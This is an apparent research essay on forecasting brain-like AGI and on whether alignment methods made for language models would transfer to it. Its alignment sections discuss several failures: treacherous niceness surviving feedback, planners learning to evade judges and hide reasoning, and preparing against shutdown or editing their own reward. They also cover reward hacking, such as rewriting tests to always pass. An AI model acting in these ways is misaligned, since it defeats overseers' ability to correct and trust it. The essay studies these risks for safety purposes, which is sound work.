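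Suppose 2,000 possibly relevant papers appear each week and two of them bear on a milestone. If the AI catches 90% of the relevant papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the experts receive about 22 papers a week, only about two of them relevant. If two experts each spent an hour on every paper, they would need 44 hours a week in total, roughly one full-time job. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the experts' workload depends mostly on the error rate on irrelevant papers. If the AI wrongly flagged 5% of those, the experts would receive about 100 papers a week. To find out how many relevant papers the AI misses, the organisers could add some papers whose correct classification they already know. Checking a random sample of rejected papers would work badly because the sample would rarely contain a missed one.

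At least one of the experts should favour a rival theory. If the experts agree that a paper may meet a milestone, the milestone's status changes to "announced". It changes to "confirmed" only after another laboratory gets the same result. Replication might take weeks for a machine learning claim with public code, but a year or more for an experiment on living animals, so the tracker would need to fund replications that nobody else has a reason to do.

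Finally, people and AI systems would forecast when each milestone will be met. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave event $i$, and $\theta_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Can AI predict scientific results?

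*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, the best-known test in neuroscience, which was built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Test-takers saw two versions of an abstract, the original and one with the result changed, and had to pick the original. Language models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Even on the questions where they rated their own expertise highest, the neuroscientists were right 66.2% of the time. The models did better than the neuroscientists in every subfield, including the one that covers plasticity.

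The models needed the background and methods to do this, as they did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences that differed. Memorisation is unlikely to explain their performance, because they did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excel at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. They can apparently tell which results usually follow from which methods without reading as a scientist would. This helps them notice surprising results, but a major discovery about the cortex might break the usual patterns.

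The task is also much easier than real prediction because the right answer is on the page. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, sometimes as a number or in their own words. Models got 14–26% right and experts about 20%. The experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence.

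Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence. BrainBench instead measured how much more surprising one abstract was to a model than the other, and found that confidence measured this way did track accuracy. A tracker might therefore get better estimates from the probabilities a model calculates internally, although many companies don't let customers see these.

Forecasting a milestone is a different task, because nobody has yet done the experiment. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the approach that worked from four options 79.2% of the time. When predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date,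 it was right 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

That second result is probably less bad for a tracker than it looks. Many of the questions were about very specific findings, such as whether a certain kind of opioid drug would strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without increasing its side effects. The false versions differed from the true ones in small details. Milestones are broader, and forecasters can watch progress towards them for years. Companies have also released stronger models since GPT-5.4.

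GPT-5.4's predicted dates were on average 9.5 months late. It predicted the opioid result for November 2029, nearly four years after the result appeared. Some of this lateness comes from the test's design, since GPT-5.4 had to predict dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster might correctly think that an advance is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, but the test would include its date only if it came early, and the forecast would then look late. A warning system should still correct for any real tendency to predict advances too late, since that is more dangerous than predicting them too early.

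Newer models still have trouble turning evidence into probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) gave models up to 16 related experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

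Good rankings can go with bad probabilities because the models' estimates were mostly too low. A forecaster who gave every true hypothesis 25% and every false one 10% would rank them perfectly and still score

$$\tfrac12(0.25-1)^2+\tfrac12(0.10-0)^2\approx 0.29$$

Training fixed much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on past results, rewarding it for accurate probabilities, and their best version scored 0.177. When they left one area of biology out of the training, the model's probabilities in that area stayed on about the right scale, but it ranked the hypotheses less well. A tracker would therefore work better with a model trained on plasticity results in particular.

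This training needs questions with known answers, but the ten milestones may take decades to resolve. The organisers could add hundreds of smaller questions that resolve within months, such as whether a particular slice experiment will replicate or whether a new preprint will report plateau-driven plasticity in another cortical layer. Forecasters would learn from these, and their scores would show whose long-range estimates deserve more weight.

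Prediction markets are a cheaper source of forecasts, but they are poor at measuring small probabilities. The market about an HRM-based language model stood at around 10%. A bettor certain it wouldn't happen could pay 90 cents for a dollar, but would have to wait months to earn the 10 cents. At 3%, the profit would be only 3 cents, so few people would bother to push the price any lower. A market like this can show that bettors think something is unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, a difference that matters for AGI risk.

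### What could go wrong

The number of papers is easy to track but nearly useless as a measure of progress. A new grant programme can double the number of papers on "brain-inspired" AI without any of them showing how error signals reach the right synapses. Press coverage is a worse measure, because a single result can produce a preprint, a company announcement and a dozen news articles, which could be mistaken for separate signs of progress. A tracker should group everything that comes from the same data and count it once.

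Asking several AI models for their opinions can create the same illusion. On BrainBench, the models found the same questions difficult, with an average correlation of 0.75 between any two of them. If the errors of $n$ forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five models and a correlation of 0.75, that is 1.25. The correlation between models and neuroscientists was only 0.15, so adding a person to a panel of models would probably help more than adding another model.

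Hype can affect both the people and the AI systems tracking progress. A company that wants investment will describe its model as brain-like, and an AI system that reads the announcement may repeat the description. The tracker can guard against this by counting a machine learning milestone as met only after outsiders have run the system without its brain-inspired part, as ARC Prize did with HRM.

Unpublished work is the hardest problem. BrainBench and CUSP contain only announced results, so they cannot measure how well anyone would guess what a company has kept secret. The organisers could ask researchers in confidence or watch for groups that stop releasing their code, but they would learn much less this way than from papers. For each milestone, they should publish the probability that somebody has announced it and the probability that somebody has reached it. The gap between the two would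 show readers how much might be hidden.

### Tracing neurons

AI has made more progress at tracing neurons through microscope images than at any other step in studying cortical learning. In the map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. Schons gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, so the time depends heavily on the animal and on how complete the tracing has to be.

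The fly figure agrees with the largest finished project. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the paper on the male fruit fly, reports that 29 proofreaders put in about 44 person-years over three years. At 2,000 hours a year, this is 32 minutes for each of the fly's 166,000 neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that people and software had made 1,046,656 corrections to the MICrONS map of mouse cortex by September 2024, and that some neurons were still much less complete than others.

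Google's PATHFINDER joins fragments of neurons and then judges whether the result has a plausible shape. Schons gives its proofreading rate as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If this refers to an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would need

$$\frac{450\times10^{9}}{67{,}200}\approx 6.7\ \text{million hours}$$

or about 3,350 person-years. Without PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement, it would be about 280,000.

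A later result supports this estimate. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a model trained on 1,795 mouse axons to generate artificial ones, which experts could not distinguish from real ones. Adding these to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4%, which Januszewski and Rieger say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. This implies that proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,570 person-years without the improvement. Human checking is still the slowest step, but several hundred proofreaders could now finish a mouse brain within a decade.

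Proofreaders' corrections can also train software to do their work. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that learned from proofreaders' past decisions on the male fly. It could find 90% of the joins between fragments with 20% of the usual effort, and the team let it make about 200,000 joins with no human check. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts expect the cost of proofreading to fall below $100 per mouse neuron soon, compared with the roughly $1,000 that Schons gives.

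Such automation will speed up mapping, including comparisons of trained and untrained animals, which would reveal more about learning than one large map.

### Searching for learning rules

A computer can also search for a plasticity rule instead of waiting for a theorist to propose one. The programmer first writes down a large family of rules, for example

$$\Delta W=\sum_{a,b,c}\theta_{abc}\,x^a y^b W^c$$

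where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, $W$ is the synapse's strength, and each exponent can be 0, 1 or 2. The basic Hebbian rule is the member of this family in which only the coefficient of $xy$ is not zero. The computer tries different coefficients $\theta_{abc}$ in a simulated network and keeps those that best reproduce a recording, or that help the network learn a task.

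This family has 27 possible terms. A program that tried every combination of them would test about 134 million rules, before adjusting the coefficients. At one minute per rule, 10,000 chips would finish in about nine days. But O'Reilly's rule is not in the family, because it compares activity at two different times. Adding the earlier activity of both neurons raises the number of terms to 243 and the number of combinations to about $10^{73}$. No computer could try them all, so the program needs good guesses about where to look. Language models could supply these guesses because they are trained on the neuroscience literature, and they can also write the simulations.

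The larger difficulty is that several rules may fit the same recordings, and computing power alone cannot determine which is correct. AI could help by picking the most informative next experiment. For instance, to distinguish O'Reilly's rule from the continuous update rule, it should choose a test in which only the sending neuron speeds up, rather than one in which only the receiving neuron does.

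Igoe and colleagues automated this kind of choice by training a model to estimate how much information each possible experiment would provide. In tests on existing data about genes and drugs, it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best general-purpose model. The same approach could in principle work for synapses, though there are far fewer results to train on, and somebody still has to think of the candidate rules.

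### AI agents as researchers

Large groups of AI agents can already analyze a neuroscience dataset quickly. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research on millions of mouse brain cells. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents took 32 minutes to analyze the data, connecting the effects of disrupting different genes with the scientific literature. The project team estimated that one person would need months to a year, though it did not time anyone.

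Experts compared 20 reports from the large team of agents with reports from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the team's report in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. But the experts didn't check whether the biology was correct. For example, one lead connected a disrupted gene to cholesterol production and possibly to neurodegeneration, which can only be confirmed by laboratory experiments.

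Choosing what to work on is harder to automate than reading. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let one AI system both propose a learning rule and judge whether the evidence supports it.

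These weaknesses could shrink quickly. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models averaged 65% in Hong's test. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. Epoch's work is also not neuroscience, and in mathematics AI systems have found original ideas that experts missed. But research on the cortex has nothing like a proof checker to reject bad ideas, so a model with poor judgement would waste months of laboratory time.

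### Experiments take their own time

A mouse takes days or weeks to learn many laboratory tasks, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. Faster reasoning by AI cannot shorten these periods. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the many steps of brain emulation, because the main bottlenecks involve handling tissue, and much of the skill required takes years of practice. The same limits apply to most experiments on learning.

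Consider an imaginary three-year study in which AI becomes 84 times as fast as people at everything done on a computer:

| Work | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training the animals and recording their neurons | 12 | 12 |
| Preparing and imaging the tissue | 6 | 6 |
| Proofreading | 12 | 0.14 |
| Analysis and modelling | 6 | 0.07 |
| Total | 36 | 18.2 |

The whole study is only about twice as fast. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

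$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Here $f$ is one half, so even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed of the work. Better choices of experiment could help more than faster analysis. If they let a laboratory do one such study instead of two in a row, 72 months of work would take about 18, a fourfold speedup. Robots and larger laboratories could run more experiments at once, but they could not remove the wait when each experiment depends on the last.

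AI agents can test brain-inspired algorithms without waiting for experiments on mice. Automation should therefore bring forward the machine learning milestones more than the neuroscience ones, so whoever tracks progress should check small-scale machine learning results most often.

### Would a public tracker speed up what it watches?

A good tracker would show everyone which approaches are working, including people who want to build AGI. When the HRM warning appeared in 2025, one reader asked its writer not to publicise promising architectures, because AI developers read the same website. The writer replied that the papers were already well known. This is a fair defence of listing published results, which AI companies can have their own models read anyway.

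That defence is weaker for analysis. A tracker that explained how three obscure findings fit together, or ranked the experiments most likely to reveal the cortex's algorithm, would do part of the research for its readers. An AI that picks informative experiments is especially sensitive because its output is as useful to a laboratory as to a forecaster. Even a probability without any analysis could have an effect, since a jump from 10% to 40% might lead investors to put money into brain-inspired start-ups the same week.

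The organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the questions, the status of each milestone and a rough probability, while keeping the detailed analysis private. Researchers with worrying unpublished results could report them in confidence to a small group, which would pass them to a government AI safety institute. The group could publish a digital fingerprint of each private report, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. This would let it show later that it had not rewritten its forecasts.

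Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't correct a mistake, as ARC Prize did with the HRM alarm, if the warning is kept private. Officials who receive a private warning might also respond by funding a race to build the system. Computer security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, but no comparable fix exists for a dangerous learning algorithm, so a delay is useful only if the people warned can do something useful in that time.

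For results that are already public, the benefit of an open tracker probably outweighs the small help it gives developers. Private reporting makes more sense for unpublished results and for analysis that shows how to combine published ones. The organisers should decide whether to report a finding publicly or privately before the AI writes its full analysis, because detailed instructions are harder to contain once they are written.

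## Would alignment methods made for language models still work?

A warning is more useful if people already know how to make the new system safe. AI companies developed their methods for this for use on language models. The methods address technical alignment, which *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* defines as building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended. How well they would work on the new system depends more on whether its builders train it on human behaviour or only by reward than on the cortex's learning rule.

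### The imitation argument

Byrnes expects most of the methods to fail. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) begins its argument with an odd feature of pretraining, which turns what a model observes into what it does. When the next word in a text is "sorry", training makes the model more likely to produce "sorry" in similar places. Byrnes thinks nothing in the brain works like this. If you see a man queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but you join him only if you want some. People copy each other selectively. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, and avoid it if someone they despise does.

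On this view, language models mostly behave decently because they absorbed human habits along with human abilities, and people who are kind in ordinary text rarely have an ulterior motive. A brain-like system would instead get its motivations from its reward function. Unless that function included something like human social instincts, the system would learn about kindness as a fact about people and be kind only when it benefited from doing so.

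Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that ends when betrayal becomes advantageous, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Human feedback removes most of the third kind, but it rewards both kinds of niceness equally because they look the same. Suppose 70% of the behaviour starts as lasting niceness, 2% as treacherous niceness and 28% as the third kind. Removing all of the third kind leaves 97.2% lasting niceness and 2.8% treacherous niceness, so the ratio between them stays at 35 to 1. If the shares instead start at 0%, 2% and 98%, the same feedback leaves only treacherous niceness.

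A system built without imitation learning might not be treacherous, since it might have no long-term plans. Byrnes answers that people want AGI for long projects, so developers would keep working until it had long-term goals. That is plausible, but the danger would then depend partly on what developers choose to build.

### Testing the argument on current models

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as well as imitation. In this method, a model attempts math or programming problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. If most of the models' ability now came from this training and they still behaved well, the imitation argument would be much weaker.

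In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes estimates that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information a language model gets from training, even if it uses half the computation. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in reinforcement learning a checker grades each answer once, and an answer may be thousands of tokens long. One source guessed that reinforcement learning uses 20% of the total computation, and Byrnes says it could be more than half.

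He also gives a made-up example. Before training, a model has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a certain problem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Counting each doubling of the chance as one bit, the two contributions are

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}}\approx 322\ \text{bits}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}}\approx 10\ \text{bits}$$

A commenter objected that bits are a poor measure of what matters for safety. Much of the information from pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. A system's goals might take very little information to specify, so a little reinforcement learning could change them a lot. Byrnes agreed with much of this and does not know how quickly reinforcement learning weakens a model's niceness.

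Reinforcement learning may also create abilities that seemed absent before. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that it enabled models to solve problems they had never solved in any number of attempts. Byrnes suspects that the training only made the models more reliable at steps they could already do. If a solution needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. This is a good explanation for mathematics, but it gives little reassurance about safety, because a long deceptive plan could also consist of familiar steps.

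The way models misbehave gives Byrnes some support. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats in 2023, had learned purely by imitation, and its outbursts seemed recognisably human. Newer models more often cheat to reach a goal. However, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 exploited flaws in its tasks and that Claude 4 did this much less. Byrnes replied that removing cheating people can see is weak evidence about plans a model might hide. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) came about because the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code was so capable and still friendly. Byrnes's account predicts a mixture of decency and ruthlessness, so neither kind of anecdote is strong evidence against it.

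A better test is how models' behaviour changes as they move further from human text, and researchers can run it now, without waiting for a brain-like system. In July, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians could understand the models' new results using ideas they already had. The strange construction in October's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests this may be changing. If models continue to produce unfamiliar ideas through reinforcement learning and still behave well when there are no signs that they are being watched, the imitation argument will become much weaker.

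### Could a brain-derived system also imitate people?

Byrnes's concept of brain-like AGI excludes imitation, but engineers would not have to follow that restriction. A network that predicts text, like Salvatori and Forasassi's, can also write it if a programmer uses its predictions as its output. A brain-derived learning rule could therefore produce a system that starts by imitating people, much as a language model does.

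Companies would have good reason to do this, because human text is a cheap source of knowledge. Greenblatt expects such hybrids. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that human feedback, interpretability and control (restricting and monitoring an AI that may be hostile) would transfer "straightforwardly". *My research agenda and work* also predicts that the first transformative AI will be a language model with added human-like abilities.

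This is the best reason for optimism about existing methods, but the benefit might not last. A hybrid that learned from internet text and then spent years learning from rewards would resemble a language model trained with far more reinforcement learning than any current model.

### Feedback and written principles

To train a model on human feedback, a company has people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which they prefer. The company then adjusts the model to earn high scores $r$ from this judge, with a penalty for departing from the pretrained model $\pi_0$. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

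$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and there are two possible answers. If the pretrained model gave one of them 10% of the time and it scores 3 points more than the other, its share rises to 69%. An answer that began at 10⁻⁵⁰ would need a lead of 115 points just to draw level. Feedback therefore mostly selects among things the model already does, which is why Byrnes calls it a "gentle thumb on the scale".

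A system that starts from random connections has no sensible behaviour to select from, so it has to learn everything from reward. A strong penalty for change would stop it from learning. With a weak penalty, it would search hard for anything that scores well, including behaviour that the judge scores highly by mistake. Learned judges are vulnerable to this. In 2022, researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders rather than by playing well. Training the program took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

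Some companies use an AI judge to check answers against written principles. Byrnes thinks a capable planner may learn not to get caught, because any judge of behaviour can punish only the wrongdoing it detects. Commenters pointed out that spam filters work well and that a judge can be as intelligent as the system it judges. Byrnes replied that engineers improve spam filters after each failure, whereas an AI's first successful escape might be irreversible. A judge that could follow a planner's long projects would also have to be a planner, and somebody would have to align it first.

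Even if feedback gave a system good values, those values would have to last through continual learning. Greenblatt expects honesty and loyalty to last if training really instils them, because an honest person asked to build an honest successor would try to do so. Another commenter compared such values to disgust at picking up insects, which a person might happily leave out of a robot helper. Researchers could begin to settle the question by giving small, continually learning systems a trait and measuring how long it lasts.

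### Visible reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies search it for signs of cheating. This works only if the model has to think in writing and people can understand what it writes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so longer reasoning usually has to go through text. Training the model to imitate human writing helps keep that text close to ordinary language.

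In July 2026 Byrnes judged that models' reasoning was sometimes odd but still mostly legible. Commenters replied that legible reasoning can still omit or misrepresent what determined the answer. One commenter added that transformers are popular partly because they can learn efficiently from text. If reinforcement learning uses a larger share of compute, companies will have less reason to keep a design that makes models reason in words.

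A brain-like system would meet neither condition by default. Activity could circulate inside its network until the system reached a decision, as when a person silently works out how to get a sofa through a door. Its makers could require written plans, but a deceptive system could leave out whatever it was hiding. Even an honest system's notes might become unreadable. Byrnes gives the example of a teenager in a first number theory class, who couldn't understand the notes they would write many years later as an expert.

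### Interpretability

Interpretability should transfer better, because many of its tools do not depend on how a network learned. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect from a network's activity whether the network is representing a particular idea, such as deception. Researchers can then change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. They could use the same methods on a brain-derived network. If the cortex approximates backpropagation, it might also represent ideas in similar ways to existing networks, but its different architecture and experience could still lead to very different representations.

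Reward-driven planners may have an advantage here. In the design Byrnes expects, one part of the system learns to estimate how good each plan is. If researchers could interpret that part, they might discover the system's goals before it acts.

Byrnes's January 2026 revision gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability:

- Some knowledge may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming.
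- There would be millions of entries to study.
- The entries would keep changing as the system learned.
- A company that kept pausing its system to examine it could lose to a careless competitor.

AI analysts might be able to handle the number of entries and how fast they change. If an analyst needed one minute per entry, a thousand copies could examine a million entries in about 17 hours. If 1% of the entries changed each day, seven copies could keep up. These figures are illustrative, and an idea that no person or AI had met before would take longer than a minute. Byrnes also worries that an AI supervisor would have to learn the stronger system's new ideas to judge them, and that learning them might change the supervisor's own motives. This is speculative, but it is a reason to check the analysts too.

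### Testing before release

Companies that test a system before release assume that people will use the same system they tested. This is roughly true of a language model with fixed weights, but not of a system that keeps learning. Byrnes compares such a system's training to a childhood. Parents influence a child who lives with them, but an adult who has spent years in a distant city keeps whatever habits work there. Similarly, a brain-like system's behaviour would eventually depend on its reward function and environment, and hardly at all on its early training.

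A company could freeze the weights at release. The tests would then remain valid, but the system would lose the ability to learn from its work, which is much of what would make it valuable. As a compromise, the company could let the system keep learning, test a saved copy every week, and go back to an earlier copy if it fails. This should catch gradual changes in behaviour.

It might not catch deliberate deception, because a skilled planner that expects its makers to switch it off would prepare for that. Greenblatt expects weaker versions to come first, which is reassuring because their attempts at deception would probably fail visibly. Byrnes doubts that seeing such a failure would show anyone how to build a system without the motive to deceive.

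Outside checks would also become harder. An AI that had spent six months building a company would base each decision on everything it had learned there. A weaker AI that checked one decision in a thousand could not judge that decision without learning most of the same things.

Continual learning has one safety benefit. If the system wrongly expects an action to be rewarding, the actual reward corrects that expectation afterwards. Byrnes sees two exceptions. The system might take an irreversible action, such as editing its own reward function. It might also avoid an experience that would change its goals, as a person may refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted.

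### Designing the reward function

Byrnes's main alternative is to work out what the reward function should contain. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that this should be its own field, because researchers have mostly studied how to maximise rewards. Existing ideas include curiosity, partial credit for progress, and inferring a reward function from what people do.

Programmers have to reward something they can measure, and a program can earn the reward without doing what they intended. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests could replace them with a line that always reports success. Programmers can fix such loopholes one at a time in a game, but they could not list every loophole available to a skilled planner in the real world.

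Byrnes thinks the reward should depend on what the system is thinking as well as what it does. People can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will discover, so they learn more than how to avoid being caught. An artificial version would need a way to detect the thought of deceiving someone, and the system might learn to think in ways the detector missed. In February 2026, Byrnes published a "highly contingent" defence of using interpretability during training.

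Several readers doubted that programmers could write down human values. Byrnes answered that the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code in the genome seems to be enough, because people learn most of the details of what they value during life. But nobody has written that code. In a discussion on *We don't tend to imagine humans directly building superintelligence*, another researcher suggested training the reward function on artificial examples of good behaviour. Byrnes thought they at least agreed that no function for judging behaviour would stay reliable all the way to superintelligence.

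An AI's motives may not have to be human-like to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only need to produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually encounters where it could go rogue. A strong aversion to deceiving people might be enough, even without compassion. The essay concedes that an AI with ambitious goals could look for the nearest harmful plan that doesn't violate its scruples.

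### The hypothalamus before the cortex

Byrnes takes the fact that most people are not ruthless as evidence that a good reward function exists. *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as a working example to study. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) adds that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too.

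These instincts seem to originate in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control aggression, and others that control parenting. Byrnes would like neuroscientists to understand such circuits well before anyone understands the cortex. If researchers understood the cortex first, engineers would have a powerful learning algorithm without knowing how to make it care about people.

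The field is moving in the opposite order. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the regions that work with it. Byrnes thinks the cortex is the easier problem, since it may repeat one algorithm while the hypothalamus has hundreds of specialised circuits. Work on the hypothalamus should do less to bring AGI closer, because understanding an innate circuit for parenting does not explain how the cortex learns.

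Asterisk argues more broadly that neuroscience can contribute to AI safety, and that some of the most relevant insights will come from how the brain's steering system trains its learning system. Little money goes to such work. Byrnes estimates that technical alignment research unrelated to language models receives well under 1% of about $150 million a year. The Astera Institute employs both Byrnes and O'Reilly, so it funds work on the brain's motives as well as its learning algorithm.

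There are serious doubts about copying human instincts. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* expects evolution's solution to be a jumble of partial fixes that would confuse AI designers. Byrnes expects a simpler set of rewards, but neither has the circuit diagram. The instincts also have to connect to ideas that each brain learns for itself, perhaps with help from innate detectors for faces and voices. An AI that grew up among other AIs might feel compassion for them but not for people.

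Even if the programme succeeded, it would bring problems, because human drives include spite and a desire for status, and people with great power often behave badly. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees, so evidence from mice may also be misleading. These are good reasons not to rely on the programme, but it is so small that doubling it would cost less than many single AI experiments.

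### Would the rules catch such a system?

Several rules for advanced AI depend on how much computation went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A 2023 presidential order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

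A brain-derived system could fall well below these thresholds:

| Estimate of training | Operations | Compared with EU threshold | Compared with California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| A human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 10% | 1% |
| A human lifetime, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 100 times | 10 times |

Continual learning complicates the count of training operations. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's total. If a system trained with 10²⁴ operations kept learning on 10,000 H100 chips, it would pass 10²⁵ after about ten days and 10²⁶ after about four months. Byrnes's smaller system, running on ten chips, would need more than 30 years to reach even the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

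The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. This is the most useful provision for this case, but someone has to notice the system first. The Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, so a system used only internally could go unnoticed for a long time. Regardless of what it built, a ten-person start-up would also be exempt from California's heaviest duties.

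A threshold low enough to catch Byrnes's smaller system would also cover many harmless projects. A better trigger might be a capability, such as learning new professional skills for months without retraining, or matching a language model after training on a hundredth of the text. Such a rule would need good tests and honest reporting from developers.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* was fairly optimistic that governments could regulate even cheap superintelligence if people became alarmed in time. Byrnes was less hopeful, noting that research to make viruses more dangerous was still legal after the COVID pandemic, and that the Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons despite a treaty.

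### What each milestone would justify

The case for acting depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. Extra research is cheap and would be useful even after a false alarm. Halting a company's project is expensive, so it should require a confirmed result. The actions proposed below follow this reasoning.

| Confirmed milestone | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Map after learning, or strength from images | Using the same methods on the hypothalamus and brainstem |
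| Circuit that separates theories, or rule in a learning animal | Building small networks on the surviving theories and trying interpretability tools on them |
| Errors reach the right synapses, or prediction for a new task | A large increase in funding for reward function design, and confidential government inquiries about related work at AI companies |
| Credit over minutes | Testing whether small systems keep their values as they learn over long periods |
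| More from the same data | Independent replication within weeks, alignment tests before each increase in size, and new legal triggers that do not depend on computation |
| Continual learning | Repeated tests of saved copies, and a legal duty to keep the ability to restore them |
| One algorithm for several senses | Very little by itself, since transformers can already do this |
| All three machine learning milestones in one system | A halt to further scaling until outside researchers have examined the system and its reward function |

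The halt would be the hardest to arrange, because the system might be less than two years from superintelligence and its makers might be a small company with no legal duty to report it. Legislators would need to create the power to order a halt while the evidence still matched an earlier row. Researchers would also need to start designing reward functions early. If they waited until one system had passed all three tests, they would probably have to choose among ideas that nobody had tried on a capable learner.
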